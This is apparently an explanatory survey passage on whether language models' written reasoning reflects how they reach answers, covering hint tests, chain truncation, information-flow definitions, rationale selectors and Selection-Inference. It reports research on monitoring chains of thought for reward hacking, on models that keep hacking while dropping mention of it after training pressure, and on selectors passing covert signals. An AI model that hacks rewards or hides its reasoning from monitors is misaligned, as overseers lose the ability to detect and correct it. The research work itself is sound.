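# Making AI reasoning chains faithful by construction: restricted context and deterministic tools

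## Why might a model's written reasoning not be its real reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. At each step it takes in its context, which is all the text it can read at that moment: the developer's instructions, the user's question, any accompanying documents, and whatever the model has written so far. It then outputs the next piece, which is added to the context. The model's only other source of information is what training has stored in the network's weights.

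Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT) or chain for short, before they answer. Around 2022, researchers found that asking a model for these steps raised its accuracy on many tasks, and developers have since trained "reasoning models" that write long chains without being asked. Much of the gain probably comes from the model being able to read back the partial results it has written and build on them.

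The chain also matters to people who oversee AI systems, because it is in ordinary language and seems to show what a system is about to do and why. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a typical arrangement in which one model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text behind them. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's o3-mini in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), looking for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a high score instead of doing the task. A monitor that read the chain could be far more effective than one that saw only actions and outputs. For one trick, in which a model quit its tests early so that they appeared to pass, the monitor caught 60% of cases from actions alone and 95% with the chain,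 according to *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a popular explainer from Naru News. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers invest in this kind of monitoring, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

All of this presupposes that the chain has something to do with how the model reached its answer.

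### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

A reasoning chain is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the answer. The usual definition comes from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who wrote in 2020 that a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which is how convincing the chain looks to a human reader, and from correctness, which is whether the steps and the answer are right.

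A question from an algebra test shows how the three can differ. In a population, 30% of people own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What share of the whole population has at least four? The answer is 0.30 × 0.24, or 7.2%, which is option (D) of five.

Suppose a model picks (D) because (D) was the answer to every earlier question in its prompt, and then writes out the multiplication. The chain is plausible and correct but unfaithful, because the multiplication isn't why the model picked (D). If the model instead misreads 24% as 20%, multiplies, gets 6% and answers accordingly, the chain is faithful but the answer is wrong. A model that wrote "the last few answers were all (D), so I choose (D)" might be giving a faithful account, though no reader would find it convincing.

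An overseer can catch errors in a reasoning chain by checking each line, but this won't show whether the chain is faithful. The first of these three chains is unfaithful even though it contains no errors, so testing for faithfulness requires an experiment.

### Two tests from 2023

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's reasoning chain would mention a bias planted in the prompt. In one version, the prompt opened with several solved multiple-choice examples, arranged so that the correct answer was always (A). The researchers compared the model's answers to new questions with and without this arrangement, so they could attribute a systematic shift towards (A) to the bias. The answers did shift, but the chains gave reasons drawn from the content of the question and contained almost nothing about the pattern. The design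 became the template for later "hint" experiments, though it detects only influences that an experimenter has thought to plant.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the chain and left the prompt unchanged. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks, and sampled 100 chains for each question. The chains averaged about four sentences. In the truncation test, they cut each chain after zero sentences, one, two and so on, asked for a final answer each time, and counted how often it matched the answer from the full chain. If the model gives the same answer without the chain, the chain was probably post hoc, meaning that the model wrote it for a conclusion it had already reached.

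In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include an error, the original model continued from there, and the researchers again asked for the answer. In one example, the television question, the error changed 24% to 20%. The continued reasoning arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%, so the answer plainly followed the written reasoning in this case.

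How much the final answer depended on the chain varied by task. On three sets of grade-school and elementary science questions, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, the algebra set that includes the television question, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. This dependence did not track how much the chain improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the chain raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet answers depended on it more than they did in any other task except AQuA.

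Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the chain helps only by giving the model more computing time, and whether its wording hides a code. Replacing the chain with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain the chain's benefit. Paraphrased chains worked about as well as the originals, which counts against a hidden code. These results are for one model from 2023, and the researchers offered each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof of faithfulness. Their finding on model size has held up best. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful chains, since a model that can answer without written reasoning has less need of it.

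### The shortcut from prompt to answer

Why is any of this possible, when the model writes the chain first and the answer second? Because order on the page is not causation. When the model writes its answer, the chain is in its context, and so is the original prompt. Two routes therefore lead to the answer:

- prompt → chain → answer
- prompt → answer

The second is the shortcut. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) built a general account of faithfulness on this picture in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer, and they set three conditions for a faithful chain.

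The first is sufficiency, meaning that the chain determines the answer. Formally, H(A|C), the entropy of the answer given the chain, is low. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, so H(A|C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the chain. It is zero if the chain leaves only one possible answer, and log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, if the chain leaves five equally likely answers.

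The second is completeness: once the chain is known, the prompt adds nothing about the answer. Formally, I(P;A|C) is close to zero. I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Written out,

I(P;A|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|P,C),

which is the uncertainty left after reading the chain, minus the uncertainty left after reading the chain and the prompt together.

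Suppose, for example, that half of the prompts for the television question include a note that a professor guessed (C). The model writes the same correct multiplication either way, but answers (D) without the note and (C) with it. Given only the chain, the two answers are equally likely, so H(A|C) is 1 bit. The prompt and chain together determine the answer, so H(A|P,C) is 0. The difference of 1 bit is the information that reached the answer through the shortcut. If the model had written "the professor suggests (C), so I will go with that" whenever it followed the note, both entropies would be 0.

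The third property is necessity, meaning that A depends causally on C, so changing the chain changes the answer. Transcripts cannot establish this. A model could settle on an option straight from the prompt and then always write a chain ending in that option. The chain would pass as sufficient and complete, because anyone could read the answer off it and the prompt would add nothing further, yet it would have no effect on the answer. Detecting this requires changing the chain itself, which is why Lanham and colleagues had to cut and corrupt their chains. The biases planted by Turpin and colleagues mainly test completeness.

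The first two properties are more closely linked in their formulas than in their verbal definitions. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy it reduces, so a chain with H(A|C) of exactly zero must also be complete. In practice the two properties can differ because Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency with a separate model that reads the chain. That model can predict the answer from the chain even when the model that wrote the chain took its answer from the prompt.

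The three properties concern the step from chain to answer, but an influence can enter earlier, while the model is writing the chain, and closing the shortcut does not prevent that. For example, the professor's note might lead the model to misstate a figure in the chain and so calculate (C) as the answer. The answer would then follow from the chain, the prompt would add nothing, and altering the chain would alter the answer, but the chain would not reveal the note's influence to a reader.

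### How recent models fare

Hint experiments on newer models still find omissions. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested models trained to reason at length. By Naru News's account, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its chain mentioned the hint only about one time in four. Jia and colleagues gave models hints with GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four frontier models then judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint's influence. The rate of acknowledgment was 89.4% for Qwen3-8B but 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, the larger model.

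*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) is the widest survey of necessity. Basu and Chakraborty deleted one sentence at a time from the chains of 16 models and recorded how often the answer changed. Across 486 medical questions, deleting any one step changed the answer of Claude Opus 4.6-R less than 2% of the time, although a step can look necessary to a reader. In their opening example, a patient has kidney injury and mottled skin two weeks after a cardiac procedure. Step 3 of the chain notes a raised count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, as a sign of an embolic or allergic process, and the final diagnosis appears to depend on that step. The next table gives some of their results for judging whether a film review is positive and for grade-school mathematics.

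| Model | Answer changed when one step was deleted: film reviews | The same: mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not available | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty sort this behaviour into three modes. In "genuine reasoning", the chain improves accuracy and individual steps matter, as with o4-mini on five of the six tasks. In "scaffolding", the chain improves accuracy but individual steps matter little. Kimi-K2.5, for example, got 2% of the mathematics questions right when told to answer directly and 96% with a chain, yet deleting a step almost never changed its answer. In "decoration", the chain doesn't improve accuracy and individual steps don't matter.

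That last result is a reason to interpret the low figures carefully. The test removes only one sentence, so if a later sentence repeats the result, or if two sentences independently support the same conclusion, the deletion will change nothing even when the model relies on the chain throughout. Kimi-K2.5 clearly needs its chain for mathematics, even though it does not need any particular sentence. A high rate is therefore good evidence that the answer depends on the chain, but a low rate may reflect either a shortcut or redundancy. The study's tests on artificial reviews support this, since steps mattered more when no single step revealed the answer. Deletion changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time on reviews with a single cue and 35% of the time on reviews with conflicting cues ("terrible acting but beautiful story").

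Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high scores to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, but the cause remains unsettled. They had to infer from Grok-4's behaviour whether it had received such training, and they cite Han and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

A model's answer can depend heavily on its written steps and still be influenced by something in the prompt that those steps leave out. The larger DeepSeek-R1 models depend heavily on their steps in mathematics, yet a smaller related model left the hint out of its chain in nearly half of the cases Jia and colleagues examined. This comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differ. But Basu and Chakraborty found a similar pattern within a single sample, where the models whose steps mattered most were also more susceptible to sycophancy,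 the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe.

Recent measurements cover two abilities that would make chains less informative. The first is solving problems without written working. AISI estimated how long a strong competition student would need for the hardest mathematics problems a model could solve this way. The figure was at most about 6 minutes for models tested earlier and about 40 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to a Chinese technology news story, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). On problems within that range, the model doesn't need the chain it writes. The second ability is controlling what goes into the chain. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) reported that models had little such control. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found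 that development choices affect both abilities. Base models that predict text better also reason better without a chain, and reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase control. OpenAI expects chains to become harder to monitor as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, concluded that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

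### Why policing the text is a weak remedy

Penalising a model for reasoning about cheating, or rewarding it for candour, can change what it writes in its chain without changing what it does. A model penalised whenever its chain discusses a reward hack can avoid the penalty by giving up the hack or by continuing to hack without discussing it, which is often the smaller change.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of training on the chain by analysing an existing run in which the training signal acted directly on the model's written reasoning (the passage is reproduced on the forum LessWrong in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Over the course of training, hacking-related vocabulary became 61% less frequent in the chains. The hacking itself did not decline, and features of the solutions associated with it became 26% more common. An overseer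 who tracked only the chains would therefore have thought the model was improving. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the chain rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The run was small and not part of a production model, so the exact rates may not carry over. The inference about cause is still fairly strong, because talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run where Google hid the reasoning from the training signal. OpenAI had found a similar effect in 2025. According to Naru News, when its researchers penalised a model for discussing tricks in its reasoning chain, the model used the tricks less often but didn't stop, and it no longer mentioned them.

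Training models to disclose what influenced them has a better record. A July 2025 instalment of the research digest *AI safety at the frontier* reports that "verbalization fine-tuning", which teaches a model to acknowledge reward hacking in its reasoning, cut undetected exploitation from 88% to 6%. This is useful, but it leaves the shortcut in place. The model has learned to mention a kind of influence that its trainers had in mind, and its answer need not depend on what it mentions. Asking for better reasoning achieves less. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, its chains grew from about 12 steps to nearly 18, but the share of step deletions that changed the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

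Some newer methods block the direct path from prompt to answer during training, without targeting the wording of the reasoning. These are structural approaches, which change what the answer can depend on.

### Two structural remedies

One structural remedy is to restrict the context. If the shortcut exists because the model can still read the prompt when it answers, the designer can remove the prompt. In the television example, a fresh copy of the model would receive only the line "30% own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so multiply" and would have to answer from that. The professor's note would no longer be in the context, so it could not affect the answer directly. The designer can also restrict context earlier in the process, by limiting which parts of a document a model may use for a decision or which statements it may use for a single inference.

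In the other remedy, a deterministic tool makes the final inference instead of the model. Such a tool always returns the same output for the same input. The model writes its chain as code or logical formulas, and a solver, such as a Python interpreter, derives the answer. Given 0.30 × 0.24, the interpreter returns 0.072 regardless of any professor's guess.

Whether a fresh copy of the model or an interpreter produces the answer from the chain, a model that has read the full prompt usually still writes that chain. If it writes 0.20 where the question had 0.24, the fresh copy or the interpreter will use the altered figure to produce the answer.

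## Can a model be forced to decide from a selected part of its input?

Before language models wrote chains of thought, researchers tried restricting context on a simpler task, text classification, in which a model assigns a label or a score to a text. One module, the selector, reads the whole text and picks out some of its words as the rationale, which takes the place of the chain. A separate module, the predictor, receives only those words and gives the answer.

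### Learning which words to keep

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced this design and tested it on beer reviews whose writers had rated each beer's look, smell and taste separately. A good rationale for a five-star look rating would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The two modules learned together from only the reviews and ratings, without any example rationales.

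The selector gives each word a probability of being kept and then samples a mask z, a row of ones and zeros in which z_t = 1 means that word t stays. The predictor reads the words that stay and estimates the rating. Training adjusts both modules to make the following cost as small as possible on average:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The squared error trains the selector to keep words that are enough to predict the rating. The sum after λ₁ counts the words kept, which penalises long rationales. The sum after λ₂ counts the switches between keeping and dropping, which penalises scattered ones. The researchers set λ₁ and λ₂ to weight the two penalties. Five neighbouring words from the middle of a review incur a penalty of 5λ₁ + 2λ₂, while five isolated words incur 5λ₁ + 10λ₂.

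The mask makes this cost hard to minimise. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each internal weight would change the cost. Such a change can slightly alter the probability of keeping a word, but the gradient can't pass through the sampled mask because its values can only be zero or one. Averaging the cost over every possible mask would avoid the problem, but a review of average length here (145 words) has 2¹⁴⁵ masks, or about 4 × 10⁴³, which is too many to evaluate.

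Lei and colleagues instead used an identity that turns the gradient into an average over samples:

gradient of the expected cost = E[cost(z) × ∂ log p(z|x)/∂θ]

Here x is the text, θ stands for the selector's weights, and p(z|x) is the probability that the selector gives to the mask z. The method, called REINFORCE, needs only a few sampled masks per text, but its estimates have high variance (they change a lot from one sample to the next) because a few masks cover almost none of the possibilities. Each mask also yields a single loss for all its words, so an irrelevant word gets the same credit as an informative one in the same sample.

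The design still worked well on the beer reviews. When the selector kept 14% of the words to predict the rating for look, 96.3% of the words it kept came from sentences that human annotators had marked as being about look, compared with 80.6% for a model that picked words by attention weights. Any word from the right sentence counts as a hit, though, so the figure shows that the selector found the topic but is weaker evidence that the chosen words explain the rating.

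### Training the modules separately

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, removed the need for REINFORCE by breaking the link between the two modules during training. Their method, FRESH, has four steps:

1. Train a support model on full texts to predict the labels. Jain and colleagues used BERT, a language model that reads a whole text at once and is often adapted for classification.
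2. Score the importance of each word to the support model. The score can come from attention, the weights with which the model combines information from different words, or from gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to each word.
3. Turn the scores into a rationale by keeping either the k highest-scoring words or the unbroken span of k words with the highest total.
4. Train a new predictor on the rationales alone, and give it nothing else when it is in use.

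The scores do not need to faithfully explain how the support model decided, because FRESH discards that model's answer and uses only the new predictor's. Choosing k replaces the length penalty, and choosing between single words and a span replaces the penalty for scattered selections.

Jain and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets, using BERT-based models throughout. The table shows the macro F1 score of each method's better-scoring variant. Macro F1 combines precision and recall and averages the result over the labels, and a perfect score is 1.

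| Task | Text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues' method | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Finding of a medical trial (Evidence Inference) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of long film reviews (Movies) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Truth of an answer about a passage (MultiRC) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

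FRESH lost almost nothing on long film reviews, which tend to repeat their verdict. On single sentences, which average 17 words, using it nearly doubled the shortfall from a perfect score. Its scores on the single sentences also varied much less over five training runs, ranging from 0.80 to 0.82, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 for the older method.

To see whether the rationales made sense to people, Jain and colleagues took 100 texts per task and showed each rationale to three annotators. The annotators identified the sentiment of film reviews 92% of the time from FRESH's unbroken spans, compared with 99% from passages that humans had chosen. They rated the spans 3.9 out of 5 for readability, and 3.6 when FRESH picked separate words. But they also reached 84% accuracy with random spans of the same length, so much of the success comes from the redundancy of the reviews. On MultiRC, they reached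 69% with FRESH's spans, 65% with random ones and 87% with human-chosen ones.

### What the predictor's restricted view guarantees

Both designs guarantee that the predictor used only the selected words. If the mask is held fixed, changing a discarded word cannot change the answer. In use, however, the mask is not fixed. The selector reads the full text, so changing a discarded word can alter which words it keeps, and that can change the answer. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH cannot explain why it selected a particular rationale or how the predictor gets from the rationale to its answer.

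This still allows the selector to make the decision itself. Suppose it reads all of a short film review, "The plot drags, but the two leads are superb and I left the cinema smiling," and in effect classifies it as favourable. It then keeps only the "the" before "two". When it classifies a review as unfavourable, it keeps an "and" instead. Because the modules train together, the predictor learns that "the" means favourable and "and" means unfavourable, and it answers correctly.

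Lei and colleagues' cost function favours this arrangement. The penalty is λ₁ + 2λ₂ for keeping "the" and 3λ₁ + 2λ₂ for keeping "leads are superb". The prediction may be better too, because the single word conveys a verdict based on the entire review, including the complaint about the plot. The rationale also meets the three conditions that Jia and colleagues set for a faithful chain: it determines the answer, the rest of the review adds nothing once the rationale is known, and swapping "the" for "and" reverses the answer. Yet a reader who sees "the" learns nothing about why the system classified the review as favourable.

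In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), Yu, Chang and colleagues named this failure degeneration. In their simplest example, the selector keeps the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. They also found milder forms in trained systems. When one reviewer compared a beer's appearance to swamp water, a selector kept only ". looks", "no" and "no".

Such a code can arise without anyone designing it, even when the data contain no misleading pattern. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each beer review, so its choices were effectively random. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little evidence of sentiment.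 The first predictor had fitted accidental patterns and did much worse on new reviews.

This is overfitting, and the two modules do not yet share a code. But once the predictor responds to an accidental pattern, ordinary joint training rewards the selector for supplying it, which strengthens the pattern. In an example Liu and colleagues picked to illustrate the problem, a selector reduced a favourable beer review to a single full stop, and the predictor still gave the right answer.

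### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, use the term "Trojan explanation" for any rationale that carries information in a way its readers would not expect. Such a rationale may encode information in the position or number of its words, or in the punctuation among them. The model that selects the rationale can also signal one label by leaving out the evidence for all the others. A model that writes a free-text chain has even more ways to encode information, because it chooses every word.

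To look for such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess each system's decisions from the mask alone, without the words. On IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%, it correctly guessed 69.1% of the decisions made with Lei and colleagues' method and 54.2% of those made with FRESH. On AG News, where chance is 25%, the figures were 41.4% and 35.4%. The masks therefore contained information about the decision that a reader of the selected words would probably miss. This doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions, since favourable and unfavourable reviews might simply place their telling phrases differently.

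A rationale can also look sensible without showing what the selector based its decision on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine this review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data, and that the developers have trained the selector to imitate rationales written by people, who would avoid giving that word as a reason. The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but sends "disappointed" to the predictor, which also classifies the review as negative. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the answer, even though "Iran" is not in the rationale.

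They call this a dominant selector. It is harder to notice than a stray full stop because "disappointed" is a plausible reason and the predictor interprets it normally. The hidden influence enters earlier, when the selector chooses the word.

### Attempts to stop the signalling

Training the modules separately, as FRESH does, prevents them from developing a code together because the predictor's success has no effect on the selector. However, separate training does not make the selection neutral. The support model has learned the task and read the whole text, so its scores can depend on the answer it predicts, and the new predictor learns from any pattern those scores leave in the rationales. This may be why the mask still revealed something about FRESH's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a rationale could be a true summary only if the selector had no access to the final task, and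 they knew of no model that met this condition.

Yu and colleagues put a check on the discarded words instead. They add a second predictor, which reads only what the selector has left out and tries to guess the label. The selector then pays a further penalty,

max(L_kept − L_discarded + h, 0),

where L_kept and L_discarded are the losses, or prediction errors, of the two predictors and h is a margin. The penalty disappears only when the discarded words predict the label worse than the rationale does, by at least h. In the film example, the selector has discarded "leads are superb", so the second predictor does well and the penalty is high.

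This helped most with a selector that Yu and colleagues had introduced to raise accuracy. It first predicts the label from the full text and then chooses words with the label as an extra input, which as a side effect makes degeneration more likely. The next table gives the results on beer reviews when the systems kept about 10% of the words. Precision is the share of kept words that match human annotations.

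| System | Accuracy | Precision of the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 87.6% | – |
| Lei and colleagues' method | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Selector that knows the predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| The same, with a check on discarded words | 86.2% | 85.7% |

Without the check, the selector that knew the label nearly matched the full-text model, but its rationales were much worse. The check restored most of their quality but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

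The check did not remove all the evidence from the discarded words. On a harder set of reviews, with two possible labels, a predictor that saw only those words was right 73.6% of the time, down from 85.8% without the check. People who read only the discarded words guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% when they read the words discarded by Lei and colleagues' method. The penalty also has no effect on what the selector adds to a rationale, so the selector could keep "leads are superb" and still include an extra word as a signal.

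Liu and colleagues propose a change to the predictor's training. They first train a third module, an attacker, to search each review for words that would make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats "the" as a sign of a favourable review, the attacker can find a "the" in an unfavourable one. They then train the predictor to give both labels equal probability when given the attacker's selections. The attacker succeeded very often against standard models, but after this training its success rate fell to around 50%, close to chance.

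The rationales also improved. In hotel reviews rated for service, their overlap with human annotations rose from an F1 score of 33.5 to 47.1 out of 100, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 97.5% to 97.0%. An attacker is less useful against a dominant selector, because a predictor that treats "disappointed" as negative has learned a normal association. If "Iran" really is more common in negative reviews, developers would have to correct that correlation in the data.

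*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) follows that approach. It builds on 2021 work by Plyler, Green and Chi, who added edited copies of the training texts in which the relevant words and the label change while the rest stays the same. If the edits were perfect, the irrelevant signal would no longer carry any information about the label, so selecting "Iran" would not help predict it. The method only helps with correlations that the editing breaks.

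### Deciding first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg's own proposal, predict-select-verify, reverses the order. The predictor first reads the full text and decides. The selector then looks for a subset of words that leads the same predictor to the same decision, and the system verifies that it does. The answer comes from the full text, so accuracy does not fall, and the selector cannot influence a decision that the predictor has already made.

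In exchange, the method no longer restricts what the predictor can use. It guarantees that the selected words are enough to produce the decision, but not that they did produce it. A full-text predictor could classify the Iran review as negative because of "Iran", while the selector selects "disappointed". Verification would still succeed as long as "disappointed" alone also gives a negative result.

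Jacovi and Goldberg make the method more informative by asking why the model chose one label over another. A user marks the words that seem to support the other label, and the system searches for the smallest addition to them that restores the model's original decision. In one test, a model had classified a business story about a fault in Siemens mobile phones as science and technology. An automated version of the search found that the model would have chosen business from the body of the article alone, and that adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to change its decision. This helps find errors, but the model can still use the whole article.

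Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, also start from an ordinary full-text classifier. Their method, MaRC, adjusts a mask for each text until the visible words strongly indicate the label and the hidden words do not, with penalties that favour compact passages. On film reviews, MaRC's rationales matched human ones better than those of the other after-the-fact methods it was compared with, with an F1 of 0.473 against 0.436 for the next best. This match is evidence that the rationales are plausible to people, but the classifier never had to work from the rationale alone. MaRC is also slow, taking two to three minutes per text with BERT.

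### Text unlike the training data

A selector trained on restaurant reviews may choose the wrong words in film reviews, and the predictor cannot recover what the selector dropped. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, measured this with six collections of reviews. They trained models on each collection and tested them on two others, which gave 12 training-test pairs. They compared FRESH with a full-text BERT model, and compared HardKuma, which learns its masks through a smoother approximation than REINFORCE, with an older type of full-text network.

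HardKuma's score was statistically indistinguishable from the full-text model's in 9 of the 12 pairs, and FRESH's in 5 when it used either of its two best scoring methods. Each comparison rests on only five training runs, so a real difference could easily go undetected. Similar scores also don't mean that either model performs well. In one of HardKuma's nine pairs, where the models were trained on IMDB and tested on the review site Yelp, HardKuma scored 47.2 and the full-text model 41.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, both too low to be useful for a task with two labels.

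The clearest failures came from models trained on Yelp. When tested on IMDB, HardKuma scored 73.3, compared with 84.5 for the full-text model. FRESH did worse on SST, which consists of single sentences. It scored 59.3, compared with 86.8 for the full-text model, even though it used the scoring method that had done best on most other pairs of training and test datasets.

The selectors seem to have carried over patterns from their training data. HardKuma kept about 11 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a typical Yelp review and about as many from the IMDB reviews. The word scores that FRESH relies on showed a similar effect. For the phrase "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", models trained on film reviews gave weight to "funny", while the model trained on Yelp focused on "behavior".

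### Better accuracy and a dispute over measurement

Training has become easier since 2016. Many systems now predict with a hard mask but treat it as smooth when calculating gradients, which avoids REINFORCE. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) used this technique with a BERT model that kept about 10% of each text, and reached 91.2% accuracy on IMDB, compared with 91.4% for the full text. The smallest model tested scored 87.7% with the full text and 86.3% with the selected text, but the latter rose to 89.2% when the model also learned from the larger model's rationales and predictions.

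The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task. When Dai and Goebel applied the same approach to sorting images into 20 categories, with about 15% of each image visible, the accuracy of their largest model dropped from 94.7% to 83.0%.

A model can predict accurately from a few words that are bad reasons for its prediction. Dai and Goebel still prefer accuracy as a measure, because scoring a rationale by its overlap with the words humans chose can penalise a system for correctly showing what it used. If a model diagnoses cancer from the name of the hospital on a report, a rationale consisting of that name lets the reader see that the diagnosis shouldn't be trusted. Liu and colleagues reject accuracy because a predictor can score well from meaningless signals, and they measure overlap with human annotations instead.

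Each side is right that the other's measure is weak. A perfect code would score very well on accuracy, and a dominant selector that imitates human rationales would score very well on overlap. Neither measure tests why the selector chose those words. To test that, an experimenter would have to change words outside the rationale and see whether the selection and the answer change, as in the replacement of "Iran" with "Hawaii".

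Dai and Goebel accept that the two modules can still learn covert signals. They expect a student model that copies a validated teacher to have less freedom to develop them, but their accuracy figures do not test this. Their system also replaces discarded words with blanks, so the predictor still receives each remaining word's original position. For systems built this way, the guarantee has to cover the positions of the words as well as the words themselves.

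Some documents do not condense well into a rationale. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) found that a predictor given only the extracted rationale did significantly worse than one given the full report. In a related test, a Llama-3.1 model that received both the report and a previously generated explanation had a macro F1 score of 0.812, compared with 0.779 when it produced the explanation and the answer together. Supplying the report again helps the model, but it also means the model can answer directly from the report without relying on the explanation.

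## Can each inference be limited to statements selected for it?

A classifier can predict a label from one rationale, but many questions need several inferences that build on each other. For these questions, a selector can pick a few statements and a second model can infer one new statement from them, which is added to the context for the next round. A reader can compare each new statement with the few it came from. This wasn't possible with the classifiers, because their predictors predicted a label directly from a few words.

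### Separate calls for selecting and inferring

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) designed Selection-Inference after testing language models on 50 tasks related to logical reasoning. The models did fairly well when a question needed one inference, but much worse when they had to chain several. Selection-Inference therefore splits each step into two calls to a model. The selection call reads the context and the question and picks the statements for one inference. The inference call reads only those statements (and a few worked examples) and writes a new one, which the system adds to the context. After a fixed number of steps, the last new statement is the answer.

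One of their examples asks what colour Greg is. The context includes the facts that Greg is a lion, Brian is a lion and Brian is white. In the first step, the model selected the two facts about Brian and inferred that lions are often white. In the second, it combined this with the fact that Greg is a lion and inferred that Greg is white. The trace shows that the model based its answer on only one other lion.

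When the researchers let the model write its selection freely, it often made up facts. So they had the model score every statement in the context by how likely it was to come next, took the highest-scoring one, and repeated this until the selection was complete. In the newer *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025), models that had to list the premises of a syllogism still made up some that would make the inference valid.

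With five worked examples and no extra training, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.75% on 10 tasks using Selection-Inference, 41.32% using an ordinary chain of thought, and 2.94% answering directly. A model 40 times larger scored 44.03% with a chain of thought. The 2.94% score exaggerates the gain over answering directly, because answers had to match the expected wording exactly. When the small model chose answers from a list instead, which also makes guessing more successful, it scored 57.31% without any written reasoning.

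Creswell and colleagues then fine-tuned separate models for the two calls on logic puzzles. The inference model exceeded 99% accuracy after 300 training steps. The selection model trained for 40,000 steps and still made more mistakes on longer problems, because the right first statement depends on the later steps of the argument. Most of the difficulty is therefore in selection, the call that can see the question.

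### What counts as a valid trace

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, turned the fine-tuned version into a complete question-answering system and defined what it should guarantee:

- A reasoning step is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s is a set of selected statements and i is the statement inferred from them.
- A reasoning trace is a context C together with a sequence of steps.
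- A trace is connected if every selected statement is either in C or the inference of an earlier step.
- A trace is valid if it is connected and every inference follows logically from its selection.

They call a system faithful if its computations mirror this definition of validity, whereas faithfulness in the usual sense does not require correct logic.

### From the context to an answer

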